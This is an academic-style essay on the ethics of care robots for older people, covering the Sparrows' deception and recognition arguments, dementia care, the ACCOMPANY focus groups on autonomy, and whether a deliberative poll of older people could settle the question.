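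The defence of designers is too generous. A company that makes a robot as lovable as it can, and can foresee that some customers will believe the robot loves them, is responsible for that belief even if it only wanted natural communication. Sharkey and Sharkey avoid the question of intent by looking at the person who is deceived. A viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because it looks like an inedible monarch. In the same way, they argue, a robot deceives anyone who comes to believe that it cares about them, whatever its makers intended. They cite Andreas Matthias, who also sees "a kind of deception" in robots that appear to have mental or emotional abilities they lack.

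The Sharkeys, however, think such deception is wrong only when it is likely to harm individuals or society. They therefore reject the sixth premise of the Sparrows' argument. They see nothing wrong with using a robot to comfort someone through a harmless illusion, whereas the Sparrows think that deliberately managing a person's beliefs is disrespectful even when the results are good. The Sharkeys' test is easier to apply to a particular product, but it requires evidence about long-term effects that hardly anyone has collected.

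### The case of dementia

Dementia is the hardest case for both sides. The idea that older people knowingly play along does not apply to someone who can no longer tell a robot from an animal. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia to prompt memories and conversation, and Sharkey and Sharkey report that many come to think the doll is a real baby. Some try to feed it, and some are willing to give up their own bed so that it can sleep. The makers of the dolls did not intend this. The second premise looks true here, since the comfort of holding the doll probably does depend on believing that it is a baby. The same belief can also cause distress, if the person worries that the baby is hungry or cold.

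The rest of the argument fits such a person less well. She cannot have a duty to see the world accurately if she is unable to. Explaining what the robot is may do no good if she forgets within minutes. Coeckelbergh would permit the deception if it improves her well-being. But his comparison with children's films invites an old complaint about dementia care, that it treats adults as if they were in a second childhood. *Granny and the robots* takes this complaint from Harry Cayton and Tom Kitwood.

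Whether it is wrong to give someone a robot depends largely on what the robot replaces. If a woman is frightened at night and a nurse could sit with her, giving her a robot seal instead deprives her of something better. If the nurse is with another resident and the alternative is a sedative, it is hard to see how giving her the seal wrongs her. The Sparrows explain why the seal is a poor substitute for the nurse, but they don't show that she is better off with neither.

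### The happy robotic nursing home

In 2015 Sparrow changed the argument so that it no longer depends on deception. He imagines an aged-care home staffed entirely by robots and full of conversation and laughter. The residents chat with robot companions that never tire of them, and a machine like a cross between an octopus and a car wash bathes them carefully. Sparrow doubts that people could flourish there. But even granting, for the sake of argument, that they are happier than they would be in an existing home with overworked and sometimes rude staff, he thinks the place is a dystopia.

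To explain why, Sparrow adopts an objective list theory of well-being, on which a life goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain, which are valuable whether or not the person wants them. He rejects the view that well-being is only happiness, because keeping people in bed on a morphine drip might make them happy but would be a terrible way to look after them. He also rejects the view that well-being is getting what one wants, because someone might want only to collect bottle tops, and people in bad circumstances often learn to want less.

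Robert Sparrow adds two goods to the list, recognition and respect. You have recognition when other people acknowledge you as a particular person and a valued member of a community. A polite official gives you this, and an insult attacks it. You have respect when your ends count equally with everyone else's, as they do when you have a vote. An assault violates it. Both goods consist in relationships between people. Robots have no inner life and are not vulnerable as we are, so in Sparrow's view they can provide neither good, and the residents are badly off even if they never notice.

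This fixes several weaknesses in the argument, which no longer depends on whether residents believe that the robots love them or on what the designers intended. It also applies to people with severe dementia, because Sparrow thinks their lives go better when others treat them with recognition and respect, whether or not they are aware of it.

But Robert Sparrow has to assume that something can be good for a person who neither wants it nor notices it. He defends this by saying that people give very similar lists when asked what makes a life go well. But they may list friendship because nearly everyone wants it, and a theory based on desires would explain that agreement equally well. He also restates the claim that robots cannot care as the claim that they cannot recognise anyone, which still depends on their having no inner life.

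Even if the theory is right, it does not establish how much recognition is worth compared with the other goods on the list. A resident might reasonably give up some of it for less pain. Sparrow acknowledges that human carers sometimes fail to provide either good, and says that we rightly regard this as a moral failing. But even if the carers are to blame, a resident they treat with contempt may still be worse off than one cared for by machines. Sparrow also overstates the case in saying that residents of the all-robot home are deprived of both goods, since they have each other and their relatives can visit by telepresence robot.

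Sparrow's most recent work applies a similar distinction to chatbots. 1News' *AI chatbots are no substitute for human friends* (2026) reports that digital companions might ease loneliness in aged care but cannot provide touch or end social isolation. Loneliness is a feeling that a machine may be able to relieve. Isolation is a fact about how much contact someone has with other people, so a woman who talks to a chatbot all day may feel less lonely and be as isolated as before. According to the research, digital companions could even make isolation worse. That would happen if she stopped seeking company, or if her family decided that she no longer needed their visits.

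## Would it settle the matter if older people chose robots?

So far, we have mostly seen other people's predictions about older people. Sparrow and Sparrow complained of the same thing in public debate. They thought enthusiasm for care robots reflected a wider habit of treating older people as problems for gerontologists and economists to solve, and they ended their article by proposing that older people themselves should judge the robots.

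### A poll with real alternatives

The Sparrows proposed a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample studies an issue with experts before voting. The political scientist James Fishkin helped develop the method. The Sparrows cite research suggesting that people who start with different views respect the outcome more than that of an ordinary majority vote. They would use the poll to test both using robots in aged care and spending research money on them.

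Most of their conditions concern how organisers put the question. Asking people whether they would rather have a robot than nobody would misrepresent the choice. The poll should also offer human care at a higher price, human care for shorter periods, and campaigns to move public spending towards aged care. It should let participants say they would prefer research on human-centred solutions to get as much money as research on robots. Participants should hear from roboticists, who could "advertise their wares", and from specialists in aged care, including critics of the robots.

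The Sparrows thought it highly unlikely that older people, if polled, would endorse robots in most of the proposed roles, and they challenged roboticists to hold such a poll. Until one was held, they wrote, it would be hard not to suspect that researchers cared more about robots than about older people.

The challenge is fair, but the prediction has little support, and the Sparrows admit in a footnote that the evidence was mixed. Pineau and colleagues reported in 2003 that older people who tried a nursing-home robot were enthusiastic about it. The Sparrows reply that people might be much less keen on a robot that a home installed without researchers asking what they thought. A preliminary survey published by Dautenhahn and colleagues in 2005 found little enthusiasm for robots in caring roles.

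The result would also depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Given a choice between a machine and a well-paid human carer with time to talk, most people would probably choose the carer. They might answer differently if the carer could come for only ten minutes. A fair poll would have to tell participants how many carers a given budget could attract, and Prescott and Robert Sparrow disagree about that number.

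### Does a wish need another person to grant it?

Advocates of care robots often say that robots would give older people more control over their lives. Sparrow and Sparrow think robots are more likely to reduce that control. They argue that a resident who tells a cleaner where to put the furniture feels in charge partly because another person gives her wish "moral weight", which a robot cannot do.

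Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, put the user's choices first. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail older people. The robot could fetch things, remind its user of appointments, detect falls and make video calls. Sorell and Draper argue that the design of such a robot should promote six values: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to carry out one's choices), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, they argue, autonomy should normally take priority, even over safety and social contact.

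Sorell and Draper's reason is that an older person is still an adult. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for his meals and laundry, but she doesn't get to choose his friends. They see no reason to treat a mentally capable 85-year-old differently. If she would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use it. If she dislikes the company on offer, she may choose to be alone. But they set a limit where she could suffer serious harm. A robot should not obey a request to drop its user from a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether the request was competent and autonomous.

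The two sides mean different things by control. Sorell and Draper define autonomy as choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, and independence as being able to do so without other people's permission or help. A woman who can get a glass of water at night without ringing for anyone has gained independence, even though nobody has deferred to her. The Sparrows care whether she feels that her wishes matter to other people. A robot could easily make her more independent while leaving her feeling that her wishes matter less to them.

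Sparrow later narrowed this gap in a footnote to his 2015 paper, where he accepts that when someone chooses a robot, other people show her respect by honouring the choice. So a daughter who arranges the robot her mother asked for gives that wish moral weight, even if the robot never can. This works well for one large decision, but less well for a resident whose main chance to be heard is through small daily requests to the staff.

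Sorell and Draper also cover fewer people than the Sparrows do. They consider people who live at home, have moderate physical disabilities and can make their own decisions, so their ranking does not directly apply to a care-home resident with dementia. They suspect that a combination of cheaper alarms, video calls and simple robots would do more good than an expensive humanoid, which is close to what the Sparrows said in 2006.

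### What people say when asked

In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of respondents said they would ban robots from care. The survey measured the general public's initial opinions, whereas the Sparrows wanted to know what older people would think after studying the alternatives.

The ACCOMPANY researchers asked people in more depth, through 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (Draper and Sorell, 2016, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*). There were separate groups for older people, for relatives and friends who looked after an older person, and for paid carers. *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015), which analyses the same discussions, reports that the older participants were aged between 62 and 95.

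The groups discussed four invented cases in which values conflicted. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and ignores her robot's suggestions that she walk to the window. Frank, 89, has one friend left to talk to about fishing and doesn't want to join an online forum. Nina, 70, is rude to her carers, so her robot is programmed to stop helping until she says please. Louis, 75, plays poker online through his robot and won't let it tell his daughters-in-law when he falls.

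Participants generally put the older person's choices first, as Draper and Sorell had expected, and looked for compromises before overruling anyone. They were happy for human carers to coax and negotiate but disliked the idea of a robot applying pressure. Several objected to Nina's robot, and one older participant called it "dreadful" to program a machine not to help her.

Falls were the main exception. Louis had once lain on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and the predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help even if he objected. Most participants would let him decide whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but would not let him switch the alarm off. This fits the exception for serious harm, though Louis might find the limits tighter than "autonomy first" suggests.

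His case also shows that a choice about care may be only partly the older person's own. One paid carer imagined telling Louis that they could no longer support him at home unless he accepted the alarm. Jenkins and Draper report that some participants thought his daughters-in-law had earned a say because they cooked and cleaned for him. Others suspected that relatives who wanted to stop the gambling were protecting their inheritance. Jenkins and Draper conclude that it can be right to limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. A carer could use that argument to justify a great deal of interference, so it matters who decides whether a limit will protect the person's autonomy later.

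These discussions were not the poll the Sparrows had in mind. The project recruited most participants from its existing user panels, so they were not a representative sample of older people. Each story began with the robot already in the house, so participants mainly discussed how someone should use it and had no reason to compare it with better-paid carers. Draper and Sorell note that the older participants didn't question the robot's presence, although carers had expected older people to resist it. That counts a little against the Sparrows' prediction, but many participants thought robots should not replace people.

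Studies of people with dementia have also had mixed findings. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot study by Wang and colleagues of a robot that talked people with dementia through tasks such as making tea and washing their hands. The older participants were curious about the robot but reluctant to have one at home. Law and colleagues found that people with mild dementia had mixed feelings, and wanted a robot that took account of their personal history, favourite activities and medication.

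### Help in the bathroom

The case for letting people choose robots is strongest for intimate care. Many people would be embarrassed to have another person wash them or help them use the toilet. Sparrow accepts that people might well prefer a robot for bathing or dressing. Borenstein and Pearson, in a passage that Felber and colleagues quote, hope robots could relieve the "frustration, awkwardness, and sense of dependence" of having to ask other people for help.

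Felber and colleagues develop this into a rule about which tasks to give to robots. They distinguish the dignity people have in their own eyes from the dignity others give them by treating them with respect. Adults learn to wash and use the toilet alone, so having another person present may damage their dignity in their own eyes, while a robot would feel more like a tool. They would give these tasks to robots and leave help with eating, hairdressing and medical examinations to people, because company is part of what makes those activities valuable.

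The rule is plausible, but Felber and colleagues mostly assume the preference behind it. They allow that people who are used to human help may not share that preference. Someone who has been washed by the same carer for three years may be more comfortable with her than with a machine. Others may be embarrassed because the carer is a stranger, or a man, or in a hurry. A robot would solve that problem, but changing the rota might solve it too.

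The bath may also be when a resident has her longest conversation of the day. Felber and colleagues answer that robots would leave carers more time, "ideally" for good conversations. Prescott hoped for the same, but whether it happens depends on the manager. Suppose a woman can choose between being washed by a carer, being washed by a robot and then spending half an hour with the carer, and being washed by a robot with no visit at all. She could sensibly prefer the robot with the visit and still think the robot without one the worst of the three. If she were asked only whether she would accept a robot in the bathroom, her "yes" could be used to justify the option she likes least.

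### Sparrow's later answer

By 2015 Sparrow thought autonomy was the most plausible argument for care robots. He thought people might choose a robot for intimate care, or because it let them stay in their own homes for longer. He also considered an objection, which he credited to Borenstein and Pearson, that his points about recognition and respect matter little when someone has knowingly chosen a robot. He granted that this has "some force" but gave three reasons for thinking it weaker than it looks.

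Robert Sparrow starts from the claim that only other people can provide recognition, so an older person who chooses a robot gives some of it up. On his objective list theory of welfare, that choice can leave her worse off even after counting the value of having made it. Draper and Sorell say he puts happiness ahead of objective measures of welfare, but he holds the reverse.

This shows that people who choose a robot lose something, but not that the loss is too great. Sparrow himself says that people can flourish with different combinations of goods, and that living a life one has chosen is probably one of those goods. A woman who lets a robot wash her and sees her carer at lunch has given up very little recognition. The argument is much stronger against a home where robots provide all the care.

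Sparrow's point about the available options is stronger. People can choose only from what is realistically on offer. If governments pay for robots instead of higher wages or social reforms, older people may eventually have to choose between a robot and no help. They will naturally take the robot, and they will probably be content with it, since people tend to adjust their wishes to their circumstances. Sparrow thinks their contentment would not prove that the policy was right.

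Something like this choice came up in the ACCOMPANY groups. One older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that Marie had agreed to the robot freely, without being told to take it or go into care. But a family carer at the same site suggested that users should sign an agreement to have the robot "instead of going into a care home". Most people would sign, but that would be very weak evidence of what they thought of robots.

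The same reasoning applies to people who prefer human carers, whose wishes have also adapted to the care they know. It doesn't justify withholding a robot from somebody who has no better option today. Sparrow has a good argument about what governments should fund, but a weak one for overriding an individual's choice.

His last reason is about power. New technology changes what people can do and how they relate to one another, as when people who aren't on Facebook miss their friends' invitations. Whoever designs a robot for daily life has to decide which of the user's activities matter. Sparrow points out that the designers are officials, wealthy companies and engineers at elite universities, while many of the users are socially isolated older people. The users' aims could easily count for less than the designers', even if each user freely agrees to have the robot.

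For example, ACCOMPANY's user panels cared most about mobility, looking after themselves and isolation, and seemed not to care about "co-learning", in which the robot and its user adapt to each other. Sorell and Draper say the project need not drop the feature. They also defend a Siena team's work on a robot that shows displeasure when its user is impatient, because this could help her keep her social skills even if she "doesn't like it much". It might, but their defence is hard to reconcile with putting her autonomy first.

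Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, make the broader criticism that most ethical work on these robots covers only the individual user and her interactions with the machine. That leaves out the people who decide which machines she will be offered. Sparrow concedes that the problem is not unique to robots, and giving older people a real part in the design would help solve it.

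### Could a poll endorse a dystopia?

In 2006 the Sparrows' test of whether using robots is ethical was approval in a well-run poll of older people. In 2015 Robert Sparrow wrote that he was inclined to call the all-robot home a dystopia even if its residents were getting what they wanted. These positions conflict if a representative group of older people hears from every expert, considers every alternative and votes for the all-robot home. The home would then pass the 2006 test even though, by the 2015 argument, its residents would be badly off.

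The poll deals well with two of his three reasons. The worry about limited options is why the Sparrows insisted on real alternatives, and a say over research money would give older people some power over designers. The poll deals less well with adaptation, since the care participants have seen would still shape their expectations. It does nothing about recognition, because a vote can't make a robot able to provide it.

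In 2015, Sparrow does not return to the poll, but he could keep it by changing what it tests. One of his examples of respect is having a vote in decisions that affect you. On that view, older people are entitled to decide about robots even if they decide badly, and he could put his case to them as one of the critics. The poll would then show whether a policy treats older people as equals, but not whether it is good for them, so the Sparrows would have to give up the idea that a favourable vote settles the ethical question.

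The deception argument raises a similar difficulty within the 2006 article. People who had studied companion robots closely could vote to give them to residents with severe dementia. Unlike the voters, many of these residents would not know what the robots were, and they could hardly take part in the poll. If the Sparrows are right that it is wrong to manage a person's beliefs for her own good, it is still wrong when other people have voted for it.

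A poll is also a poor way to decide what happens to one person. Majority support for bathing robots would not justify using one on a man who wants a human carer, and opposition would be a weak reason to refuse one to a woman who hates having anyone see her undressed. Sorell and Draper's rule of following the individual's choice works better for these decisions. A poll is better suited to deciding what governments and researchers should pay for, which determines whether the man or the woman has a choice.
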